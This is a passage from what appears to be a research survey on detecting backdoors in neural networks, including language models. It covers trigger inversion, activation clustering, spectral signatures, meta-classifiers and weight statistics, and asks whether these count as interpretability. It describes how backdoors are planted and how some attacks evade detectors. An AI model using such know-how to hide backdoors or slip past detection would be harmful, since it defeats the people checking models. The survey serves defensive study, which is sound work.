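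Liu and colleagues tried this on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, using just one clean image per label in most experiments. On average, the reconstructed triggers changed the answer on at least 90% of the remaining images for every combination of network and trigger except one on a traffic-sign detector, where the figure was 77%. Clean models usually scored much lower, although a few reached 80%.

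ABS depends on the assumption that stimulating one neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor. This held in all the backdoored models in the study. Liu and colleagues also trained networks to spread the backdoor over many neurons. ABS still caught them, but it had to examine the top 40 candidates instead of the top 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might require several neurons to act together, and testing all the combinations would take a very large amount of computation.

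### TABOR: narrowing the search

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the basic search of Neural Cleanse and tried to rule out its wrong answers. They looked at the false patterns it produced for traffic-sign classifiers. Some were scattered or very large. Some worked by covering up the sign. Others lay over the planted trigger but were bigger than it. They added four penalties to the objective:

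- The size penalty discourages large masks and stray color outside the mask.
- The smoothness penalty adds up the squared differences between neighboring mask values, which discourages scattered dots.
- The blocking penalty requires the network to classify the image correctly after the program cuts out the masked region. A pattern that hides the sign fails this test.
- The explanation penalty requires the pattern alone, with the rest of the image blank, to produce the target label.

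The last of these comes from explainable AI, where some methods explain a prediction by finding the smallest set of pixels that is enough to produce it. Guo and colleagues reasoned that, in an image with a trigger, those pixels should be the trigger. They add this condition as one more loss term, λ₆·loss(y, f(m·Δ)). The other three penalties are rules of thumb about what planted triggers look like. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker uses a simple shape in a corner, so the blocking penalty would count against a real trigger in the middle of a sign.

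Precision and recall measure how well a recovered trigger matches the planted one. Precision is the share of the recovered area that lies inside the planted trigger, and recall is the share of the planted trigger that the method recovered. For an 8-by-8 square in the bottom-right corner of traffic signs, Neural Cleanse scored 0.578 on both, while TABOR scored 0.948 and 0.984. The results were worse for a complicated trigger on larger photographs. With a Firefox logo of 100 by 100 pixels in the bottom-left corner, TABOR had a precision of 0.951 but a recall of only 0.089, so it found less than a tenth of the logo. Perhaps that fragment was enough to activate the backdoor. Both measures compare only the areas the triggers cover. They don't measure whether a person would recognize the logo, which researchers have since tested on human subjects.

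Guo and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse often failed in these tests. But *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) found almost no difference between the two methods. On traffic signs, both were right about every model. The obvious explanation is trigger size. On images of the same size, Guo and colleagues used triggers from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels, while Dong and colleagues used none larger than 3 by 3. Dong and colleagues also gave Neural Cleanse an extra rule that flags any mask smaller than a quarter of the median.

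### What the three papers set out to do

None of the three papers presents its method as interpretability research. Wang and colleagues list three goals for Neural Cleanse: detecting a backdoor, identifying its trigger and removing the backdoor. They decided against looking for anomalies inside the network, partly because interpreting internal activations was still an open problem. In their introduction, they call the interpretability of neural networks "an elusive goal" and present Neural Cleanse as a way to limit the risk of using networks that nobody understands. But they also write that the recovered trigger helps explain how the backdoor works inside the model, for example by showing which neurons it activates.

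Liu and colleagues scan a model to determine whether it contains a backdoor. Their method borrows from a technique for studying what neurons do, but they evaluate it by how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. Guo and colleagues want to restore the trigger accurately so that a security analyst can examine it and repair the model. They use explainable AI to improve the search for the trigger and don't claim to explain the network.

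These aims are a reason not to credit security researchers with ambitions they didn't have. But their methods could still count as interpretability methods, since a tool can show people something about a network even if its inventors only wanted to detect backdoors.

### The same search without looking inside

Neural Cleanse uses gradients, which normally require the weights to compute, and this might suggest that its result is about the network's internals. Guo and colleagues complicate this inference by assuming that TABOR's user sees only output probabilities, although their search also uses gradient descent.

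Dong and colleagues showed that the search can do without the internals. Their method, B3D, has the same objective as Neural Cleanse but only sends inputs to the model and reads the probabilities that come back. For every pixel it stores a probability p that the mask covers that pixel. In each round it draws 50 random masks m₁, m₂ and so on, applies them to clean images and computes the objective F for each one. It then estimates the direction in which F rises as the average of

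F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − p),

and moves the other way, so that pixels which tend to appear in the successful masks become more likely. It adjusts the colors in a similar way, by adding random noise and seeing what helps.

B3D detected backdoors about as well as Neural Cleanse, which needs the model's weights. In tests on hundreds of models, both methods gave the correct result for 100% of those trained on traffic signs and 96% of those trained on larger photographs. For models trained on small photographs, B3D was correct 97.5% of the time and Neural Cleanse 95%. B3D lost almost no accuracy when Dong and colleagues replaced the clean images with synthetic ones.

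Other researchers have reached the same result with different methods. *AEVA* (2021) also estimates gradients from the model's responses to several inputs. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate so that it doesn't get stuck. The paper calls the resulting triggers "explainable", although its method treats the model as a black box.

Gradients make it easier to search for a trigger, but they don't change the kind of result the search produces. Whether the search uses the network's weights or only queries, the pattern it finds describes what the network does with certain inputs.

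### Triggers that nobody planted

The search for a trigger always returns something, because even a clean network has some pattern that will push most images into a given label. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect looks for the smallest adversarial patch, which is a patch optimized after training to force a label on any image. The method works as a detector only because such patches tend to be large in clean networks and small in backdoored ones, but there are exceptions.

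When Liu and colleagues examined the clean models with high scores, they found patterns that looked like antlers and caused most images to be classified as "deer". Most deer in the training set had antlers, so the network had learned to rely on them. In *Training with More Confidence*, Wang, Ding and colleagues call such backdoors, which nobody planted, natural backdoors.

Planting one backdoor can also create another. Dong and colleagues found that a model with a backdoor for class 0 also had an equally small trigger for class 9. This was common when the planted trigger was a single pixel. B3D flagged extra backdoors in 33 of the 43 traffic-sign models with one-pixel triggers. Finding these extra backdoors is useful to someone who wants to know what the network will do, even if they might count as mistakes when the detector is scored.

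Reconstructed triggers are hardest to interpret in models from the internet, because nobody can check whether a backdoor was planted. Liu and colleagues downloaded 30 models that estimate age or gender from a face. For one of them, ABS found a pattern that made the model put 88.1% of 1,000 test images in the 25-to-32 age group. The next highest score among the 15 age models was 57%. The pattern shows what the model does but not why, and the cause could be a planted backdoor or just bad training. Liu and colleagues call the model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty", which is about as much as the evidence supports.

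### Inversion in language models

The search is harder in text, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words). A program can't change a token slightly, the way it can slightly darken a pixel. A language model can also produce any text, so there is no short list of labels to try in turn.

The Trojan Detection Challenge moved to language models in 2023 and removed the second difficulty by telling entrants which outputs the backdoors produced. Entrants had to find the triggers. The highest recall was about 0.16, where 1.0 would mean recovering all the planted triggers. Sampling plausible sentences without searching the model did about as well.

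The entrants' searches found strings that produced the target outputs, but many strings nobody had planted also produced them, and entrants had no reliable way to tell these from the planted ones. In the image models, a recovered pattern was often in the same corner as the planted trigger and looked something like it, so a person could guess the trigger from the pattern. But an unintended string may have nothing in common with the planted phrase. A person who finds one can predict the model's output for that string, but it gives them little help in predicting when the backdoor will appear in use.

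This result need not conflict with Reese and colleagues' 2026 judgment that inversion was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI. A detector only has to decide whether a model is backdoored. If short strings force a strange output much more easily in backdoored models than in clean ones, the detector can use any such string as evidence, even if it isn't the attacker's phrase.

### How much of the model a trigger explains

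Neural Cleanse returns both a score, called the anomaly index, and a reconstructed trigger pattern. Whether it counts as an interpretability method depends on which one the defender uses. Wang and colleagues planted backdoors for many labels in a traffic-sign model. Once more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, the anomaly index stopped working because small masks were no longer unusual. But the search still recovered the right trigger for every backdoored label, and the patterns looked like the planted ones. A defender who read only the index would have missed an attack that they could have seen in the patterns.

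Such a pattern meets the middle definition of interpretability, which includes any understandable finding about what a model does. The finding is easy to test by adding the pattern to new images and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. A person who has seen the pattern could pass Doshi-Velez and Kim's counterfactual test. The finding can be true of the network even if the pattern doesn't match the attacker's trigger. But it must also mean something to a person, and a scatter of colored dots or a meaningless string may not, even if it changes the answer every time.

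Inversion doesn't meet the narrow definition because it doesn't describe the model's computation. As with a saliency map, two networks that work differently could produce the same pattern. Wang and colleagues' experiments with switching off neurons do provide some information about the inside of the model, but they are additional experiments that use the recovered trigger as a tool. Their results also show how much the trigger leaves out. In the traffic-sign model, the top 1% of neurons alone could produce the backdoor's effect, but stopping it required removing nearly 30% of the layer.

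ABS comes closer to explaining the model. It intervenes on the network directly, identifies a neuron, and supports a short causal explanation in which the trigger pattern raises the neuron's activation and that activation produces a particular label. Liu and colleagues tested both links, so the finding is more than a correlation between a neuron and a trigger, and it gives researchers a place to start.

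The neuron is still only part of a mechanism. ABS doesn't explain how the earlier layers recognize the pattern, or what the later layers do with the neuron's signal. It shows that the neuron can produce the target label, but not that the backdoor needs it, and Liu and colleagues usually found several neurons in the same model that could each produce it. In terms of Hu and colleagues' distinction, ABS shows that a neuron matters to the behavior, but not what the neuron computes. Finding that out would require tracing the connections on both sides of the neuron, which a scanner doesn't need to do to determine whether a model has a backdoor.

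## Do statistics of a network's activations show what it represents?

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger the defender has never seen. A defender who holds the training data may already have images containing the trigger, and only needs to separate them from the clean ones. Two methods from 2018 do this by looking for patterns in the network's activations. Chen and colleagues use activation clustering, which splits each label's examples into two groups based on their activations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, rank each label's examples by how far their activations lie along one direction. Both methods use the network's internals, but they return a list of suspect training examples.

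### Activation clustering

In a backdoored traffic-sign classifier, an ordinary speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a note stuck on it both get the label "speed limit", but for different reasons. The network responds to the features of a speed-limit sign in one case, and to the features of a stop sign plus the note in the other. Chen and colleagues expected this difference in mechanism to show up in the activations. Their procedure is as follows:

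1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Group the examples by label.
4. Within each label, compress each example's activations to ten numbers, because distances become less informative when there are very many dimensions. The compression uses independent component analysis, which looks for a few separate signals that combine to produce the data.
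5. Split the compressed points into two clusters with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearer of two centers, moves each center to the average of its points, and repeats.

K-means always returns two clusters, even if the data is clean, so the defender needs a way to judge them. Chen and colleagues propose three. One is size: if an attacker can poison only a small share of a label, a small cluster is suspicious. Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. For each point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The point's score is

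(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the silhouette score is the average over all points. It is near 1 for two tight, distant clusters and near 0 if the clusters run into each other.

The slowest test is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and then use it to classify the examples left out. The new network should label most of them 7 if they are real 7s, and 6 if they are 6s with a trigger and a false label. The defender divides the number of examples to which the new network assigns their given label by the number to which it assigns the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

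The experiments used handwritten digits, traffic signs and movie reviews. The digit data contained the add-one backdoor from *BadNets*. For the reviews, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews as a trigger and labeled them negative. With 10% of the digit data poisoned, clustering the activations separated poisoned images from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy. Accuracy was 100% for the signs and the reviews. Clustering the digits' raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation depended on what the network had learned.

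Chen and colleagues also merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one label and added poisoned images to it. Their algorithm still picked out the poisoned images with at least 99.9% accuracy, instead of separating the digits from each other. They attribute this to training, which required the network to distinguish the poisoned images' original class from the merged one, but never a 7 from an 8.

They then compared the three tests on ten labels, with and without poison:

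| Test | With poison | Without poison |
|---|---|---|
| Share of examples in the smaller cluster | 9% to 29% | 30% to 47% |
| Silhouette score | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.07 to 0.11 |
| Retraining ratio | 0 to 0.13 | 3.5 to 315.5 |

Only retraining clearly separated poisoned data from clean data, and Chen and colleagues recommend it as the best automatic test. Silhouette scores for poisoned and clean data overlap, and the size test barely distinguished a traffic-sign label with 30% poison from clean digits whose activations happened to split 30/70.

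All three tests can run without anyone seeing the examples, though a person may inspect the clusters to confirm the result before acting on it. Besides the mosaics of stop signs, Chen and colleagues show the average image of each digit cluster and list the typical words of each review cluster. One of the two clusters labeled 0 has an average image that is recognizably a 9. The smaller review cluster, with 479 reviews labeled negative, has "good", "fun" and the stem of the attacker's signature among its main words. A reader can work out the trigger, the false label and the true label from this, but a defender who only wants a clean dataset can delete the cluster without reading it.

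### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues also work through the labels one at a time. Write R(x) for the activations of example x at a chosen layer, and R̂ for their average over all examples with the same label. The method subtracts R̂ from every R(x) and finds the direction v along which the resulting points vary most. (In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centered activations.) Each example's score is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

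τ = ((R(x) − R̂) · v)².

The defender chooses ε, an upper bound on the fraction of the label's examples that an attacker could have poisoned. The method deletes the highest-scoring 1.5ε of those examples, which allows for some mistakes. After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

In an invented example with two activations per image, eight clean points lie at (±1, 0), four on each side, and two poisoned points lie at (0, 6). The average is (0, 1.2), so centering moves the clean points to (±1, −1.2) and the poisoned points to (0, 4.8). The squared horizontal distances add up to 8 and the vertical ones to 57.6, so the top direction is vertical. Each clean point scores 1.2² = 1.44 and each poisoned point scores 4.8² = 23.04. With ε = 0.2, the method removes three of the ten points. These are both poisoned points and one clean point,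 chosen arbitrarily because the clean scores are tied.

If the poisoned points move down to (0, 2), the average becomes (0, 0.4). The squared vertical distances then add up to only 6.4, so the top direction becomes horizontal. Every clean point scores 1 and the poisoned points score 0, so the method deletes three clean points and no poisoned ones.

Tran and colleagues prove a lemma about how far apart the groups must be to rule this out. Let μ_D and μ_W be the averages of the clean and poisoned activations, let σ² be at least as large as the variance of either group in any direction, and let a share ε of the examples, less than half, be poisoned. If

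‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then there is a distance t with two properties. Less than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than t from the overall average along v, and less than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than t. In words, the top direction separates the groups almost completely if their averages are far enough apart compared with the spread inside each group. Rarer poison has to be farther away.

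In the original example, σ² is 1, so the lemma requires a squared distance of 30, and it is 36. With the poison at (0, 2), the squared distance is 4. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the top direction in this example becomes vertical once the squared distance exceeds 5.

Tran and colleagues ran their main experiments on small photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 clean images per class. They added 250 or 500 images with a false label and a trigger, which was a single pixel, an X or an L. In the 16 runs in their main results, the backdoor worked on 74.2% to 99.9% of triggered test images. After removal and retraining, that rate was always within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method removed every poisoned image in nine runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, too few for the new network to learn the backdoor. Accuracy on clean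 images stayed between 92% and 93%.

As with clustering, the method failed on raw pixels. It also needed the right direction, since projecting the activations onto a random one didn't separate the groups. The method deletes many clean examples because it removes the same number from every label. With ε set for 250 poisoned images, it removes 375 from each of the ten labels, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 deleted images are clean. A defender with plenty of data can spare them, but the deletion of any particular image is weak evidence that it was poisoned.

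### Directions without meanings

Interpretability researchers often use tools such as linear probes and sparse autoencoders to look for directions in activation space that represent concepts. Spectral signatures also finds a direction, and activation clustering does so implicitly, since the boundary between two k-means clusters is perpendicular to the line joining their centers. If the direction separates images with a trigger from images without one, it seems to represent the concept "trigger present". By this argument, both count as interpretability methods.

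A direction can separate the two groups without representing the trigger. Suppose the attacker puts a gray pixel on pictures of planes and labels them "bird". These pictures differ from the other "birds" both in having the pixel and in showing planes. Chen and colleagues found that poisoned examples had activations close to those of their original class, which they think partly explains why clustering works. The direction might therefore represent "looks like a plane", or some mixture of plane and pixel, and we can't tell which from the scores.

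Every label also has a top direction, even if nobody has poisoned it. In one experiment by Tran and colleagues, the top singular value, which measures the variation along v, was 1,194 for clean birds and 1,613 after they added the poisoned planes. So the poison had a large effect on the activations, but the clean birds already varied a lot along their own top direction, and nobody needed to find out what that direction represented.

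A direction that separates examples well may also have little influence on the network's output. *Centered Ablation* (2026), a paper on removing directions from a network's last layer, found that the direction that best distinguished the groups was the least effective one to remove. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) used an intervention to test a direction that was supposed to represent refusal in two backdoored language models. Adding the direction to each model's activations on 128 harmful requests it had previously answered raised refusals from 1.6% to 34.4% in one model and from 0.8% to 38.3% in the other. Control directions produced a refusal rate of at most 9.4%. Removing three further directions also lowered refusal, so the original direction didn't capture all of the concept.

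Researchers have run similar tests on backdoors in image models. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), moving the activations of clean images along an estimated backdoor direction made the network predict the target label. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that removing such a direction from the weights almost always eliminated the backdoor, although adding or subtracting it in the activations worked less well. These results support the idea that a direction can carry a backdoor. But the researchers, like Gu and colleagues, already had images with and without the trigger to compare.

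Tran and colleagues deleted the suspect examples, trained another network and found that the backdoor had gone. This is good evidence that those examples caused the backdoor. It doesn't show what v represented, because they intervened on the data and didn't change the network along v. The new network starts from different random weights, so the old direction has no particular meaning in it.

If deleting the examples removes the backdoor, the defender has succeeded without knowing what the direction means, and explaining it would add work without making the model safer. But that success doesn't make these interpretability methods. An unnamed vector isn't an understandable finding, so it doesn't meet even the middle definition.

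The reply is stronger if a defender subtracts an unnamed direction and the backdoor stops working. The defender has then learned something specific about the network's internals, much as a defender using ABS does by finding a neuron that produces the target label. This result meets the middle definition, but only because the experiment gives the direction a meaning by showing its effect on behavior. Neither of the 2018 methods includes that experiment.

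A person can interpret the clusters in Chen and colleagues by looking at the examples in them. Someone who sees a mosaic of stop signs with notes on them, labeled "speed limit", learns which feature the network has attached to the wrong label, and can test this by putting a note on another stop sign. Activation clustering meets the middle definition when it is used this way, but not when a program computes the retraining ratio and deletes the cluster. A defender could also look through the images that score highest under spectral signatures, but the published algorithm has no such step. Neither method meets the narrow definition, because neither explains how the network gets from the trigger to the label.

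Security researchers haven't usually called these methods interpretability. In *TrojanZoo*, a platform for comparing attacks and defenses, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) list both under "input filtering". In a separate section, they use attribution maps, a kind of saliency map, to test whether interpretability helps against backdoors. For the target label, the maps of clean and triggered images differed by 8.52% in a backdoored network and 0.12% in a clean one.

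### Planted triggers and natural features

Both methods assume that the poisoned examples stand out from the clean ones in the network's activations. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that every defense needs an assumption of this kind, because without one a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

They support this with two examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct label, "cat". A network trained on these pictures tended to classify pictures of other things as "cat" when they added a hat. The hats work as a backdoor trigger, yet cats in hats are plausible pictures with correct labels, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. In the other example, they didn't change the training data. Adding a tennis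 ball to a picture was enough to make a network trained on ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball".

The examples show that a trigger and a natural feature can have the same effect on a network, and can even be the same object. Some triggers are still easy for a person to recognize. A white square in the corner of thousands of unrelated photographs is suspicious to someone who knows what photographs usually look like, but a statistic computed from the activations doesn't include that knowledge.

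In the worked example, the two points at (0, 6) could be images that an attacker poisoned or unaltered photographs of a rare species of bird. The average, the top direction and the scores would be the same in both cases. So a statistic described as finding "the backdoor" has found a group of examples that fits its assumption. To learn whether somebody planted the group, someone has to look at the examples or trace where they came from.

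This matters less to someone who only wants to know what the network will do, as with the deer antlers that Liu and colleagues found. Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that detecting backdoors may be equivalent to bringing out features in the data, which is close to what many interpretability researchers are trying to do. But people have to see a feature before they can understand it, and a list of deletions doesn't show them the feature.

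Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To measure a feature's strength, let g(k) be the average output, on examples with the feature, of networks trained on exactly k other examples that have it. The strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the effect of adding one more such example. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted trigger, it would make a better trigger itself, and a defense would have no reason to pick the planted one.

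They tested this on eight attacks. For each attack, they trained 100,000 networks on random parts of the data and used the results to estimate each training example's influence. They then searched for groups of examples that strongly reinforced one another and usually removed the top 10%. Networks trained on the remaining data correctly classified 83% to 85% of triggered images in all eight cases.

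The older methods did much worse in the same comparison. In the four attacks that used false labels, activation clustering changed the accuracy on triggered images by less than one percentage point. With spectral signatures, that accuracy was between 13% and 78% in those four attacks and between 72% and 86% in the other four, which left the labels correct. Khaddaj and colleagues wrote their own version of spectral signatures and used a different network, so this doesn't contradict the original results, but it suggests that those results depended on the setting. An earlier defense based on a different assumption, that poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones, did slightly better than theirs on six of the eight attacks.

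Their assumption also failed at first for one attack. The data contained so many poisoned examples that even a random half of it taught the network the backdoor, so adding another poisoned example made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The AUROC for picking out poisoned examples by strength was 0.61. Training on random 30% samples instead raised it to 0.99. Khaddaj and colleagues could calculate the AUROC and see the problem because they knew which examples they had poisoned, which a defender wouldn't know.

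### Later results

Other experiments have found cases where poisoned examples don't stand out. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to backdoors that nobody had planted. The silhouette scores of clean sets overlapped with those of sets containing triggered images, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the triggered ones. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports poor separation for subtle triggers such as a single pixel, although Tran and colleagues had some success with those. An attacker who controls training can also aim for poor separation. One attack that Pang and colleagues describe trains the backdoored network against a second network, which is trained to detect triggered inputs from the activations.

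Abad and colleagues tested spectral signatures more widely, on several attacks and network designs, using photographs sorted into 100 classes. After the defense, the average attack success rate was 41% when 0.5% of the data was poisoned and 95% when 20% was. They used each defense's default settings, so careful tuning might have helped, but a defender who doesn't know the attack has little to guide that tuning.

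Recent formal results address the need for assumptions. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) that no detector can work against every possible attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They stress that detection can still work in particular settings. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies attackers whose strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Defending against them is exactly as hard as learning if computing power is unlimited. When it is limited, defense is easier than learning, but still impossible for types of model complex enough to hide a backdoor by obfuscation.

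A trigger can be defined by behavior alone, regardless of who planted it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) asks whether there is a patch that forces a chosen label on every allowed input. By this definition, a natural feature with the same effect counts as a trigger. The paper proves that the question is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for a common type of network, which puts it in a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed patch can be hard, because it has to work on every allowed input. This is a worst-case result, so the search may still be easy for some networks, but a quick statistic can't be expected to answer the question in general.

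Statistics of a network's weights can mislead a defender in the same way. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a weight statistic that flagged every backdoored language model in the study. But it also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. The researchers had originally measured the false-positive rate only on models trained with a single recipe, and they now recommend a normalized version of the statistic for detection.

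## Can a detector that gives no reasons be an interpretability method?

A defender who doesn't know which statistic reveals a backdoor can train a meta-classifier to detect backdoored models. It usually returns a single score for each model. Some meta-classifiers classify a model from its answers to queries, so they need only black-box access. Others use the model's weights without running it.

### Classifiers that use a model's answers

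Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), the ten-query method of Xu and colleagues, starts from the problem that the defender needs backdoored models to learn from but doesn't know what the attacker did. Xu and colleagues' solution was to train 2,048 models with randomly chosen backdoors, along with 2,048 clean ones. To add a trigger to an image x, their program computes

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x).

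As in Neural Cleanse, the mask m sets where the trigger goes, and t is its pattern. The transparency α sets how much of the original image shows through. The program picks m, t, α and the target label at random for each model.

If a model has ten labels, its outputs on ten queries form a list of 100 numbers, which a small neural network turns into a score. The queries start as random noise. The defender trained these 4,096 models and can compute gradients through them, so the defender can adjust the queries and the scoring network together until the scores separate the two groups. Testing a model from outside then requires only its outputs on the ten finished queries.

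The detector's average AUROC was 0.97 across nine tests on images, speech, electricity use and movie reviews. Preparing it for handwritten digits took about 14 hours, but checking a model then took under 3 milliseconds, compared with 57 seconds for Neural Cleanse. Its AUROC was at least 0.98 on add-one backdoors, although every backdoor in its training set had a single target label. Its AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.90 on network designs that were not in its training set.

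Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, describe a similar method for images. They trained between 1,000 and 4,000 networks for each dataset and searched for a few images z₁ to z_M, at most ten, that minimize

Σₙ loss(h(fₙ(z₁), …, fₙ(z_M)), cₙ) + λ·Σₘ R(zₘ).

Here fₙ is the nth network, cₙ records whether it has a backdoor, and h is a classifier whose only input is the networks' outputs. The last term penalizes abrupt changes between neighboring pixels. With ten patterns, the AUROC was 1.00 for digits, 1.00 for small photographs and 0.90 for one design of traffic-sign classifier. A simplified version of Neural Cleanse scored 0.94, 0.59 and 0.74 on the same models.

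Kolouri and colleagues' intuition is that each pattern becomes a collection of many triggers, so a backdoored network is likely to react to it. This can't be the whole explanation for the digit models, because a classifier that used their response to a single image of unoptimized random noise also reached 0.94.

Litmus patterns are images a person can look at, like the output of trigger inversion, but they are finished before the suspect model arrives and are the same for every model tested. Neural Cleanse instead searches for a pattern in one particular model. If someone recognized a trigger in a litmus pattern, it would be from the training models, whose triggers were different from those in the test models.

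The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) discusses MNTD under explainability, but credits it with a high AUROC without access to the trigger. That is a good reason to use MNTD, but it isn't an explanation. Xu and colleagues also trained their detector on clean models alone. It was nearly perfect on one test and no better than guessing on two others, and they left explaining why to future work.

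In another experiment, Xu and colleagues filled the scoring network with random numbers and adjusted only the queries. They did this because an attacker who knew the scoring network and the queries could always train a backdoored model to pass. Without such an attack, the average AUROC was still 0.96. Since the numbers in this scoring network were random, nobody could learn what backdoored models have in common by studying them.

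### A linear classifier for weights

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, wanted to know whether a weighted sum of a model's parameters could separate backdoored models from clean ones. Their method compares models of the same design, so that each position in the list of weights means the same connection in every model. It works as follows:

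1. Flatten the model's weights into one long list. The weights come in blocks called tensors, such as the weight matrix of one layer, and the method keeps the 25 tensors that separate the training models best.
2. Subtract the weights of a reference model. Many TrojAI models started as copies of one public model, so the subtraction leaves only what later training changed.
3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that all the tensors are on a similar scale.
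4. Calculate how well each weight, on its own, separates the clean training models from the backdoored ones. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUROC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction. (A weight with an AUROC of 0.1 is as useful as one with 0.9, since the classifier can reverse its sign.)
5. Fit a logistic regression, which gives the probability of a backdoor as 1/(1 + e^−(a·w + b)), where w holds the 1,000 weights and a holds their coefficients.

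An additional step, sorting the values within each tensor, helps with many models trained from scratch. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order. Swapping two units along with their connections changes the flattened list of weights but not what the network computes.

Suppose a layer has two units with weights 0.2 and 0.9, and a backdoor raises the larger weight to 1.5. Random training puts the larger weight first in half the models and second in the other half, so neither position reliably indicates a backdoor. After sorting, the larger weight always comes second, and a classifier only has to check whether it is near 0.9 or 1.5.

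In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, where all the networks started from random weights, sorting raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 for the digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for the traffic-sign classifiers. Models that start as copies of the same network already have their units in roughly the same order, so sorting throws away useful information about location. In TrojAI's round 11, it lowered the AUROC for one network design from 1.00 to 0.80. But sorting made little difference in rounds 14 and 16, whose models also started from random weights.

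Huster and colleagues ran the same unsorted method on six TrojAI rounds, while most competing teams adapted their detectors to each round:

| Round | Task | Linear classifier (AUROC) | Best other entry (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Finding objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Finding objects in images | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Choosing actions in a simulated environment | 1.00 | 1.00 |
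| 15 | Answering questions about a text | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Choosing actions in a simulated environment | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In round 13, the test models came from a different distribution than the training models and used different triggers. The only entry that scored above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion. New triggers alone don't always defeat the linear classifier. In a separate experiment on small pictures of clothing, Huster and colleagues trained it on models with one kind of trigger and tested it on models with another. With sorting, it scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

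### The weight-norm test

Huster and colleagues also tested the common idea that a backdoored network should have larger weights than a clean one because it must react strongly to a small trigger. The usual measure of a tensor's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. They compared the average norms of clean and backdoored models for one design of image classifier from round 11. The two groups overlapped heavily, and a threshold on the norm classified models with an accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

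They then gave the separate norm of every tensor to a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. Its accuracy was 0.64 on models it hadn't seen. That is weak for a detector, but it means the norms do contain information about backdoors, even though the reason for measuring them had turned out to be wrong. Huster and colleagues write that they lack "a strong justification for why these particular features should be effective".

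The random forest had more information than the threshold, which used only the average norm. If a backdoor raised the norm of an early layer from 10 to 11 and lowered that of a late layer from 10 to 9, the average would stay at 10, but a forest could learn the pattern. This would explain how the forest detects backdoors that the average misses. It wouldn't explain why a backdoor should affect the two layers in opposite ways, or what either layer contributes to the backdoor.

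The norms are therefore statistically relevant to a backdoor, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, but don't explain how it works. They would be better evidence of a backdoor if their accuracy were 0.99, but the user still wouldn't know the trigger or how the network responded to it.

Studies of language models show that inferring a mechanism from a norm that detects backdoors is unreliable. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) examined adapters, which are small sets of weight changes that people download and add to a language model. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a statistic measuring how much the norms varied across an adapter perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, its AUROC fell to about 0.65 because the random seed used in training affected the statistic more than the backdoor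 did. On a small model from another family, its AUROC was 0.56, while the average norm perfectly separated the six adapters tested.

Lelle also intervened on the activations of different parts of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Backdoor training had enlarged the norm of the "gate" projection weights more than any other group's, but intervening on the "down" projections did more to stop the backdoor. It cut the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%, while intervening on the gate projections cut it to 10%. Nobody could have learned from the norms alone that the weights that changed most were not the strongest cause of the behavior.

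### Detectors that use only the final layer

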